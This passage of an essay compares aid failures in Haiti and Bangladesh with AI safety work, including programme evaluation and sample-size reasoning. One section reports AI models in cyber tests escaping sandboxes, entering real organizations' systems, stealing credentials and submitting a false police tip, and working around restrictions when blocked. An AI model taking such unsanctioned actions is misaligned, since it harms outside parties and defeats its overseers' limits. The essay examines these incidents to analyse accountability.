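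The victims then sued in New York. A 1946 treaty protects the UN from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity, but also requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. The victims' lawyers argued that the UN could not rely on its immunity if it ignored this duty. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015. An appeals court agreed in August 2016, holding that the UN was immune whether or not it had fulfilled the duty. The victims therefore had a right to a settlement process, but no court would make the UN provide one.

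The UN had a serious worry about the cost of compensation. At the rates the lawyers proposed, paying everyone who fell ill or lost a relative would have cost about $41 billion, roughly five times the UN's annual spending on peacekeeping at the time. Governments might also hesitate to send troops if every accident could lead to a claim. These are good reasons to bargain over the amount and to keep cases out of national courts, but they don't justify refusing to consider the claims at all.

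Philip Alston, a law professor and then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, made a similar argument in a 2016 report. He called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". In his view, careless sewage disposal was an ordinary private wrong, not a matter of policy, and the UN could settle the claims without giving up its immunity. After The New York Times obtained a draft that August, Ban's office admitted that the UN needed to do much more about its involvement in the outbreak.

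Ban apologized to the Haitian people on 1 December 2016 but did not accept legal responsibility. The UN also announced a $400 million plan, with one part to fight cholera and improve water and sanitation, and another to help the people who had suffered most. The plan relied on donations from governments, which had given about $21 million, or 5 percent, by 2020. That was about $26 for each of the 800,000 cases, compared with the $500 planned.

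The UN quickly learned what had happened. People who lived by the camp could see and smell its sewage, reporters were there within weeks, and scientists had published most of the evidence within a year. This information did not change what the UN did, because nobody who had it could make the organization pay or even respond. Public criticism from one of the UN's own experts finally led to an apology, but it was not enough to raise the money.

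### AI tests that reached real systems

Testers find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks by giving it a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which it has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They often switch off the safeguards that protect the public version to see what the underlying model can do. This is safe as long as the model can't reach any real systems.

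On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

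Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified the three organizations four days later. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search had missed. Staff found the records of it while assembling material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

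Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, except that it had given the models internet access on purpose. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In 10 of 122 runs, models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

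AISI's tests ran from 25 to 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI disclosed its breach. The institute could have cut off internet access in response. But four days is a short time, and AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to see whether people could misuse them. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

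### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During testing and internal use, Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed restricted data and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

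One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Late on 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

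The police website marked the message as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the message, on 28 September, and another nine days to tell the police, on 7 October. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. It also said, in a statement quoted by Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators".

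This may not count as harm from safety testing, because inventing tasks for random web pages sounds more like producing training or test material than checking for danger. But a safety test on live websites would carry the same risk, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations.

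A test without internet access is less realistic, and a model that notices it is being tested may behave differently. The public could then be exposed to a dangerous ability or habit that a more realistic test would have found. In its July account, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risks. People whose websites the models might reach should be part of that discussion, because they bear some of the risk and so far have had no say.

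### Who found out, and who told

| | Cholera in Haiti | Tests by Anthropic and AISI |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | More than 800,000 ill, up to 10,000 dead | A few organizations whose systems Claude entered, and others it targeted or misled; no reported injuries |
| Who noticed | Residents, reporters and outside scientists | The testers, from their own records |
| Who told the public | Reporters and scientists, while the UN denied responsibility | The testers |
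| Possible remedy | A claims commission that the UN never set up; no access to US courts | Ordinary courts, with little precedent |

The cholera epidemic killed thousands of people, while the worst known result of the AI tests was unauthorized access to some companies' systems and data. Afterwards, Anthropic looked for incidents that nobody had accused it of causing, published what it found and changed its tests, whereas the UN spent years denying responsibility for an epidemic that outsiders had already traced to its base.

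The Haitians, however, had better access to evidence. Nobody could hide a cholera epidemic, and independent scientists could collect evidence from hospitals and rivers. When an AI model enters a company's systems during a test, the best evidence is usually the test record, which belongs to the tester. Two organizations did not know that Claude had been in their systems until Anthropic told them, and the Philadelphia police would probably never have connected a spam message with an AI company.

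The people affected therefore depended on the tester being honest and thorough. Anthropic was honest in these cases, but its first search missed an incident, which it found only because an outside review was coming. There may also be much more to find, since *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) refers to reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of AI agents misbehaving.

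### What an injured outsider could do

Incident-reporting rules do little to help a person or company in this position. Under California's SB 53, the incidents developers must report to the state mostly involve deaths, bodily injuries and catastrophic risks. A false police tip would not qualify, and a break-in at a company usually wouldn't either. The law also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. Members of the public can report an incident, but only if they know about it, and only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

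Older data breach laws do require notification, but generally by the organization that held the data. If a model copied customers' personal details from a shop, the shop would have to warn its customers, but it couldn't do so until it discovered the breach.

An outsider who does find out can go to court, because AI companies have no equivalent of the UN's immunity. In California, the owner of a computer system can sue anyone who knowingly enters it without permission and causes a loss. Since January 2026, state law has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The owner would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly, which is hard if its staff believed they had sealed off the test.

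The first big test of these rules came on 29 September, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The group alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, stole credentials and uploaded malicious files (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It argues that OpenAI's staff either knew about the intrusion or deliberately avoided knowing. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

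The law group was not hacked itself, but it argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It sued under California's unfair competition law, which requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The group is asking for an order to prevent further hacking, not for compensation. If it wins, outsiders may be safer in future, but Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover its costs.

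A victim who can't prove knowledge could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Anthropic's account of the July incidents would help such a claimant, because the company concedes in it that careful checks of internet access and live monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A company that publishes a frank report therefore gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, while one that keeps quiet may never face a claim. A legal duty to notify victims would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet.

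Negligence law also works badly for small or intangible harms. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties are strangers, and the Philadelphia police could hardly show any loss from a message in a spam folder. If investigators had followed the tip and questioned an innocent neighbour, that person might have had a better claim, but would first have had to learn that the witness was an AI.

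AISI is part of a British government department, which people can sue in Britain for negligence. AISI ran the test, chose to connect it to the internet and could have disconnected it. A claimant would therefore have a closer connection to AISI than the Bangladeshi villager with arsenic poisoning had to the British surveyors.

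## No Lean Season in Bangladesh, and training programmes for AI safety researchers

No Lean Season, a programme run by the American charity Evidence Action, lent poor families in Bangladesh the bus fare to find work during the hungry months. Evidence Action closed the programme within a year of getting bad results from a trial it had helped to set up, whereas the UN resisted outsiders' evidence about cholera in Haiti for six years. Training for AI safety researchers is the safety activity most like an aid programme, because its organizers choose people, help them into new work and can check later what those people are doing. However, the organizers rarely know what participants would have done without the training.

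### A bus fare for the hungry season

In the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh, farm labourers have little work between planting and harvesting rice. From September to November their incomes fall by 50 to 60 percent, just as rice becomes more expensive, and many families skip meals. Cities and other farming districts have jobs, but labourers need money for the journey at the time of year when they have the least.

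In *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology* (2014), Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak tested whether a small payment would get people to migrate for work. In 2008 they picked 100 villages at random and 19 poor households in each. In 37 villages, local charities offered each household about $8.50 in cash if somebody migrated, and in 31 villages they offered a loan of the same size. Households in another 16 villages got only information about jobs, and the last 16 villages were the control group.

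The money raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 36 to 58 percent, and interest-free loans worked as well as grants, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017). Families of people who left because of the offer spent 30 to 35 percent more and ate an extra 550 to 700 calories per person a day. Without any further offer, migration was still 10 percentage points higher a year later and 8 points higher after three years.

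It was less clear why families needed such a small sum to make the trip. The economists' main explanation was that a family close to starvation can't risk the fare on a trip that might not lead to a job. But the economists also calculated that most families should have been able to save up for a first attempt, and they concede that they don't fully understand why those families stayed home.

### The trial at full size

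GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its top charities in November 2017, estimating that it did about five times as much good per dollar as handing out cash. Open Philanthropy then recommended an $11.5 million grant because of that status. The programme offered loans to 16,268 households in 2016 and to about 158,000 in 2017.

Evidence Action had promised to keep testing its programmes as they grew. Karen Levy of Evidence Action said in a radio report on WJCT (2019), "If we find that they're not having impact, then we'll shut it down." So researchers ran a trial during the expansion. They randomly chose which branches of a local microfinance organization would offer the loans, and compared villages served by those branches with villages served by the others.

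| Year | Households offered money | Rise in the share sending a migrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | 22 points |
| 2014 | 5,764 | 25 points where few neighbours had an offer, 40 points where most did |
| 2017 | About 158,000 | 4 points in the original districts, which could be chance |
| 2018 | About 144,000 | 12 points in the original districts, none in new ones |

The figures for the last two years come from *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary paper by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023). There had been an earlier warning in an unpublished 2013 trial, which found that the programme did not increase migration. The researchers thought political violence that year might have been the reason.

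### Loans for people who were leaving anyway

GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* describes several explanations that the researchers considered for the 2017 results. Severe floods had delayed the programme in some areas. The programme might also not work at that size, or loan officers might have lent to the wrong people. The researchers thought the last explanation was the most likely, and Mitchell and colleagues later developed it.

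About a third of households in the region send a migrant every year with or without a loan, and others would never send one. A loan makes a large difference only to a household that wants to send somebody but can't pay for the trip. Loan officers could not easily identify such households, but they could find out who migrated every year. The microfinance organization judged its officers by how many loans they made, so their safest option was to lend to men who were already planning to leave.

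The programme's own records did not show the problem. In 2017 more than 90 percent of borrowers migrated, compared with just under two thirds in 2008, so anyone who monitored only borrowers would have thought the programme had improved. In 2018 about 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and migrated, the same as in the first trial, but a comparison with villages that had no loans showed that the loans caused only about half as much new migration as before.

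Mitchell and colleagues also asked eligible households in 2018 whether they remembered being offered a loan. Just over half did, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember. The economists estimate that officers made nearly twice as much effort to reach regular migrants as people who needed the loan. This evidence is indirect, because regular migrants may remember a travel loan better. It also doesn't explain why the loans had no effect in the new districts, where households looked much like those in the original ones.

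The loan officers had local knowledge that the planners needed, but the researchers didn't survey them about how they chose customers until after the 2017 season.

### How the programme closed

GiveWell had expected the programme to achieve 80 percent of the best result from 2014. It cut this figure to 40 percent, which halved its estimate of the good done per dollar, and removed No Lean Season from its list in 2018. Evidence Action agreed with the decision and stopped raising money for the programme, though it still had more than two years' funding. It changed the programme's design and started another large trial.

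Then the partnership in Bangladesh collapsed. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, programme staff reported in February 2019 that the local partner had told them its government licences were improper and might have been obtained through bribes, and that an official was now asking for a bribe. Evidence Action ended the contract and hired a law firm to investigate. The partner largely refused to cooperate, so the allegations remain unproven. The lawyers also found that Evidence Action had reimbursed an employee for a payment of about $400 that broke its own rules, and that some of its staff had made misleading statements.

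A few weeks before the allegations, a truck hit a shed at a brick kiln in Cumilla district and killed 13 people sleeping inside. Five of them came from households that had received the programme's money. Four of the five were aged 15 to 17, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Global Innovation Fund's *No Lean Season* reports that the fund, which had awarded $2.57 million to test the programme, suspended its payments after learning of the deaths and the allegations. GiveWell does not think the accident contributed to the closure.

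Evidence Action announced in June 2019 that it would end the programme, because finding a new partner would cost too much after a disappointing trial. It did not wait for the results of the 2018 trial, which were better in the original districts. The disappointing trial alone might not have ended the programme so soon, since Evidence Action had been trying to fix the programme's problems. GiveWell supported the closure. It thought the money could do more elsewhere, though it did not consider the programme "bad" or "ineffective".

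Several things made it easier to stop:

- The main outcome was easy to measure. Either somebody from the household left for work that season or nobody did.
- The trial took place during the expansion and tested the programme as loan officers actually ran it.
- GiveWell cared about the result. It withdrew its recommendation but praised Evidence Action for running the trial, and moved unspent donations to the charity's deworming programme.
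- Evidence Action had other work. In its October newsletter, Evidence Action (2019) described a new strategy built on its existing large programmes, so closing one did not threaten the whole organization.

### What training programmes report about their graduates

AI safety training also has a countable outcome, because programmes can usually find out where their graduates work. But *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes and found none that had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety, estimates that donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

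| Programme | Who was counted | Reported result | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four rounds | 72 alumni, 46% of the total | 49% in alignment or control jobs, 29% doing independent alignment research | MATS |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 alignment course | About 330 participants | 37% working roughly full time on AI safety | BlueDot |
| BlueDot Impact, recent courses | Not stated | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot |
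| Talos Fellowship | 83 alumni | 70%, in a donation appeal | Talos |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% working in AI safety or security, in recruitment posts | LASR Labs |

These figures describe graduates but don't measure the effect of the training. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents worked on alignment, but 54 percent of alumni did not answer. The share among all alumni would be 36 percent if none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, and 90 percent if all of them did.

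BlueDot's 2022 course shows how much the counterfactual matters. Of the 123 people in the 37 percent, 18 were already working on AI safety when the course began. Using survey answers and earlier career plans, BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the others, or 6 percent of all participants, would not have been working on AI safety without the course. BlueDot believes it helped the remaining 85 find good positions sooner or do better work, which may be valuable but is different from bringing them into the field.

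Training programmes can make the same mistake as the loan officers. MATS picks the strongest applicants, who are probably the most likely to find a safety job without it. In its survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend, which Thomas-Walters takes as a sign that many were heading into the field anyway. This is suggestive, but someone who is keen to join a field can still need a mentor to get into it.

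Participants' own reports of what they gained are not conclusive. In MATS's survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines vague doubts with firm beliefs. NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes a farm advice service that users rated favourably, although a randomized trial showed that it had not improved their knowledge of farming.

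AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest and least well funded programmes, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and who might have started doing research without it.

In response to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers quickly, not to create researchers who would otherwise never have entered the field. He also pointed to alumni who started organizations. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. One such success could be worth more than dozens of job placements, and a job survey would hardly register it. But the programme's effect on speed can also be measured, by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants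 take to find their first safety job.

A graduate who got a job because of the training may still add nothing to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. No Lean Season's researchers checked for a similar problem by leaving one village without loans in the middle of an area that had them. If the new migrants had been taking other people's jobs, fewer people from that village should have found work away from home. Instead, slightly more of them migrated. None of the 17 training programmes has published a comparable test, which would mean asking employers who else they would have hired.

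### Graduates who build more capable models

The job figures can also hide a side effect of the training, which is that some alumni go on to work on AI capabilities. MATS reported that 1.4 percent of respondents, or one person, did so. It had first published 7 percent, but corrected the figure because it had counted late replies and people outside the group it was studying. Adding two of the late replies would give 4 percent, though MATS considers that figure misleading because other alumni also replied late. Another count of MATS alumni's careers found one person in capabilities for every eight in safety, or about 11 percent of the two groups combined.

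In the survey, alumni classified their own jobs, and those on safety teams at AI companies generally chose "alignment/control". A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020 to work on RLHF would honestly have chosen the same answer. People who have left safety work may also be less likely to answer a survey from a safety programme.

MATS's newer data do not resolve this. In its analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, the figures for one group of ten are 100 percent at AI safety organizations and 80 percent at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap. MATS also does not separate people who test models from people who improve them. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and so treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

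Some defenders of training argue that even a bad split would help, because safety is by far the smaller field. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But 5 percent more people are now making AI more powerful, so safety researchers may have less time. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the safety field needs people more than it needs time.

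A more useful count would record each graduate's team and project as well as the employer. An outsider who did not know which applicants had attended could then classify the work. With a comparison group, the count would also show whether the training itself leads people towards capabilities work.

### How many applicants a trial needs

Suppose that 30 percent of serious applicants would have a safety job 18 months later without any training, and that a programme raises this to 40 percent. To test this, the organizers could admit applicants by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

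(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 = 353

The 1.96 gives the trial a 5 percent chance of a false positive if the training does nothing. The 0.84 gives it 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The sum in the second bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

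| Share in safety jobs, without and with training | People needed in each group | Years of admissions at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | About 90 | 1 |
| 30% and 40% | About 350 | 4 |
| 30% and 35% | About 1,370 | 14 |

A programme that admits 100 people a year would therefore need four years of admissions to detect a ten-point rise, and another 18 months to see what the last group did. If it compared only one year's 100 participants with 100 others, it would miss a real ten-point rise about two times in three. Reporting "no significant effect" from such a trial might convince donors that a useful programme had failed.

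The comparison group can be larger than the admitted group, because following people who were not admitted costs little. MATS (2026) reports that about 600 applicants reached the final selection stage for its summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers. If MATS had chosen the 120 by lottery from those 600, the comparison group would have had four people for each one admitted. By the same method, detecting a ten-point rise would then require only about 230 admitted applicants, or two rounds.

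MATS is unlikely to do this. Its mentors are volunteers who choose whom they work with, and Kidd fears that a lottery would waste the best mentors' time. He also thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so every round matters. His concern about mentors is a good argument against a lottery among all 600, but a weaker one against a lottery among applicants whom a mentor rates about equally.

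### Near misses and pooled cohorts

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got into a programme with those who just missed. This wouldn't require any change to admissions, because programmes already score their applicants. If the scores near the cutoff are not very precise, the two groups should be similar apart from the training. A full version of this method, called regression discontinuity, also uses the scores to adjust for any remaining differences.

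MATS has some evidence that its scores are imprecise. In three earlier rounds, application information explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how well they did. These figures probably understate how well the scores predict performance, because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, who were already much alike. Even so, it is probably hard to tell the last person admitted from the first person rejected.

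For the summer 2026 round, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got in could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 24 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point rise would take about six rounds with waiting lists of that size. MATS also has no single cutoff, since each research group ranks its own applicants.

Some of the rejected applicants in the comparison group would also get training later, from MATS or another programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of applicants for that round had applied before. A small difference between the groups might therefore mean that MATS adds little to what other programmes offer, but it would not show that training in general is useless.

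Pooling data from many programmes would solve the problem of small samples. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026. A single year's graduates could be enough to detect even a five-point rise if the programmes also followed enough rejected applicants. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as a safety job and have a proper basis for using applicants' data. However, the result would be an average across programmes, so weak programmes might make a good one look worse than it is.

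A bigger objection is that funders can learn little about the best participants from near misses. A commenter who selects people for ML4Good, which runs training camps, thinks that the top three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answers that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without training. If so, the people near the cutoff may gain the most, and they are the ones a funder needs to know about when deciding whether to pay for more places.

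### Stopping because of evidence, or for lack of money

A closed programme has not necessarily failed. In 2019 Evidence Action also paused two education programmes, G-United and Winning Start, even though the share of learners who reached proficiency had more than doubled. Its *Exited Programs* gives lack of resources as the reason. Similarly, the Center for AI Policy suspended its work because funders turned it down. The funders' decision shows what they thought of the group, but it did not test whether the group's lobbying worked.

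The Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closer to stopping because of evidence. In December 2020 it announced that research it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress, and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. The institute deserves credit for saying so publicly. But its researchers were judging their own work, most of which they had kept private, so outsiders could not check whether they were right to stop or should have stopped earlier.

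None of the 17 training programmes has published a comparison of the kind that gave Evidence Action reason to stop No Lean Season. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them. It is therefore unknown whether the leaders of any training programme have ever received a bad result and, if so, what they did about it.

The programmes also have less reason to look for bad news. Kidd thinks that AI Safety Camp commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had no strong incentive to do the same. Evidence Action could close No Lean Season and keep most of its work, but an organization that runs little besides one fellowship would put its own future at risk by closing it.

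Criticism has already had some effect. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had used only in a funding application, and it now aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

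## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The table below compares each aid case with the AI safety strategy paired with it. A yes means the failure is present. The test for saviour framing, taken from the PlayPump case, is whether the people affected could refuse or change the plan.

| Aid case and AI strategy | Planners failed to ask people who knew the setting | People affected could not refuse or change the plan | Results came too late or never arrived |
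|---|---|---|---|
| PlayPumps; reports to donors | Aid: yes, women knew the old pumps were easier. AI: unknown, few groups record who used their work | Aid: yes, most Zambian users had no choice. AI: unknown, nobody records how often the public changes priorities | Aid: no, funders saw UNICEF's findings, but the campaign went on. AI: yes, in two known reports |
| Tubewells; alignment research | Aid: no, villagers could not taste arsenic. AI: no, researchers knew the technology | Aid: no, families could ignore the advice to switch. AI: yes, researchers accepted faster progress for everyone | Aid: yes, the estimate of child deaths came about ten years late. AI: unknown, no comparison group |
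| Rwandan camps; work inside AI companies | Aid: yes, survivors could identify the killers. AI: no, staff are insiders | Aid: unknown, the killers spoke for the refugees. AI: yes, the public had no vote on building the models | Aid: no, governments knew and did little. AI: unknown, many staff are worried, with no clear result yet |
| Thaba-Tseka; company commitments | Aid: yes, herders knew why they kept cattle. AI: unknown, designers knew companies but misjudged governments | Aid: yes, herders could not refuse the fence. AI: yes, company officials decide how much risk is acceptable | Aid: unknown, herders cut the fence, with unclear effect on planners. AI: no, Anthropic saw what had failed and rewrote its policy |
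| Conflict minerals law; AI laws | Aid: yes, miners knew what a boycott would do. AI: no, developers objected and won changes | Aid: yes, Congolese miners had no vote. AI: no, legislators amended the bills and a governor vetoed one | Aid: no, Congress got 17 reports and kept the rule. AI: unknown, the laws are too new |
| Cholera in Haiti; AI testing | Aid: yes, neighbours could smell the sewage. AI: unknown, two companies misunderstood each other | Aid: yes, the UN refused to hear the victims' claims. AI: yes, website owners had no say | Aid: no, the UN soon knew and denied responsibility. AI: yes, a false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days |
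| No Lean Season; training programmes | Aid: yes, nobody surveyed the loan officers in time. AI: unknown, no published survey of employers | Aid: no, families could turn down the loan. AI: no, applicants choose to take part | Aid: no, a bad trial led to changes and then closure. AI: unknown, funders' evaluations are private |

These answers are judgements, and a few could be reversed. For example, one could argue that the public did accept faster AI progress, because people chose to use chatbots.

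The most common problem in the aid cases was a failure to consult people who knew the setting. It occurred in six of the seven cases, though these were not chosen at random. None of the AI safety strategies definitely shares this problem.

The bad news rarely came too late. In five of the aid cases it arrived while somebody could still act on it, but only Evidence Action changed course. The PlayPump campaign, the governments that could have policed the Rwandan camps, the US Congress and the UN all knew and largely carried on. The larger problem was that nobody could make them act on the information. This should worry AI safety groups, because much of their work, such as testing models and publishing the results, produces information.

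The same failure is clearly present on both sides in only two of the 21 comparisons, and both times the failure is that people could not refuse. Nine of the 21 answers are unknown for the AI strategies, but only two for the aid projects, which researchers had years to investigate. Some of the pairs are also poor matches, the weakest being AI companies with the camp leaders and AI laws with the spread of violence to Congolese gold mines. The closest match is No Lean Season with the training programmes.

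### How AI safety differs from aid

Researchers can count cases of diarrhoea, but they can't count catastrophes that did not happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, points out that all studies of risk reduction have this problem. A year without accidents doesn't prove that the precautions worked, although an accident does prove that they failed.

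Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that safety work had succeeded. Suppose that the risk would be 2 percent a year without safety work, and that the work has either halved it or done nothing. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 percent if the work succeeded and 82 percent if it did nothing. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that the work succeeded at only about 53 percent.

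This weakens the comparison at the last link of the chain, but it strengthens the advice to measure the middle links. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argues that much safety work now gives clear feedback. For example, a researcher can train a model to deceive people and then check whether a new method catches the deception. That is much better than having no test, but a method that catches planted deception might still miss deception that a model learned by itself.

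AI safety groups also face companies and governments that react to what they do. Aid workers sometimes had this problem too, as when militias switched from tin to gold, so the difference is one of degree. It strengthens the lesson that planners need to know how others will respond. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, because many of them don't believe in the risks and would find it easier to recruit. His prediction is plausible, though he has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success because he is married to one of its founders.

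A less obvious reaction could make good safety research backfire. *Quotes*, a forum post that collects recent remarks about backfire in AI safety, includes an argument by the writer Wei Dai. Company leaders and officials can easily see some safety problems, and they are unlikely to release a model until somebody has solved those. They may release a model without noticing more obscure problems. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. This depends on whether companies delay a release when they see a problem. If they would release the model anyway, fixing the problem is an improvement.

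Many safety workers are insiders at AI companies, which weakens the charge that they don't know the setting. It strengthens the concern about closed groups, which people in the field had already raised. In 2024 an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made big mistakes. These were the most common answers:

- Nine thought it had relied too much on long theoretical arguments and too little on experiments.
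- Eight called it too insular. Some of them complained that it had dismissed researchers who study AI's present harms, or had ignored academia and the social sciences.
- Six thought it communicated badly with the public, though they disagreed about whether its warnings were too extreme or too timid.
- Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad.
- Four thought too many people adopted the opinions of a few leaders.

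Three also thought the field had underestimated public opinion and government. One thought it quite possible that the community had done more harm than good. The interviews were loosely structured and not everyone discussed every subject, so more of the 17 may have shared each view. Some of the complaints are now out of date, since experiments were already replacing theory at the time of the interviews and safety advocates have since helped to pass several laws. Insularity is harder to fix when people share friends and funders.

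AI safety groups want to protect everyone, including themselves, which weakens the charge of saviour framing. But it strengthens the concern about feedback, because no separate group of beneficiaries, like the women at the PlayPumps, can report that the protection isn't working.

"Everyone" also includes people who want incompatible things. Helen Toner (see *Quotes*) notes that a few AI companies would be easier to regulate than many, but that putting great power in a few hands has usually ended badly. Well-informed people also disagree widely about the chance that humans catastrophically lose control of AI, with some putting it at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 2. Suppose a policy cuts that chance by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the chance that a small group seizes power. By the 1 in 2 estimate, the policy removes five points of risk and adds one, but by the 1 in 1,000 estimate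 it removes only a hundredth of a point and adds one, which makes the world more dangerous.

Finally, some AI errors might be impossible to correct, such as one that killed everyone or gave a small group permanent control. This weakens any advice to learn from failure and strengthens the case for asking questions and running small tests beforehand. But waiting isn't always better, because a group that delays until the evidence is complete may act too late. Safety advocates can also take steps that are hard to reverse, such as helping to found an AI company.

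### Wenar's complaint about uncounted harm

In March 2024 the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar attacked effective altruism in Wired. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on or donate to AI safety. Wenar complained that GiveWell's front page gave the number of lives it thought it had saved but not the number of deaths it believed it had caused. His examples, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, included people who fished with anti-malaria bed nets and depleted their food supply, and bandits who killed people guarding a charity's cash. He compared aid to a drug with known side effects and argued that nobody in aid should claim to be doing only good, though he did not conclude that aid never works.

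The economist John Quiggin, writing on a group blog as John Q (2024), replied in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people* that Wenar listed harms without comparing them with the benefits. Quiggin first called fishing with bed nets far-fetched, but corrected this when a reader pointed to documented cases. He still considered such fishing trivial compared with the millions of lives that malaria programmes had saved.

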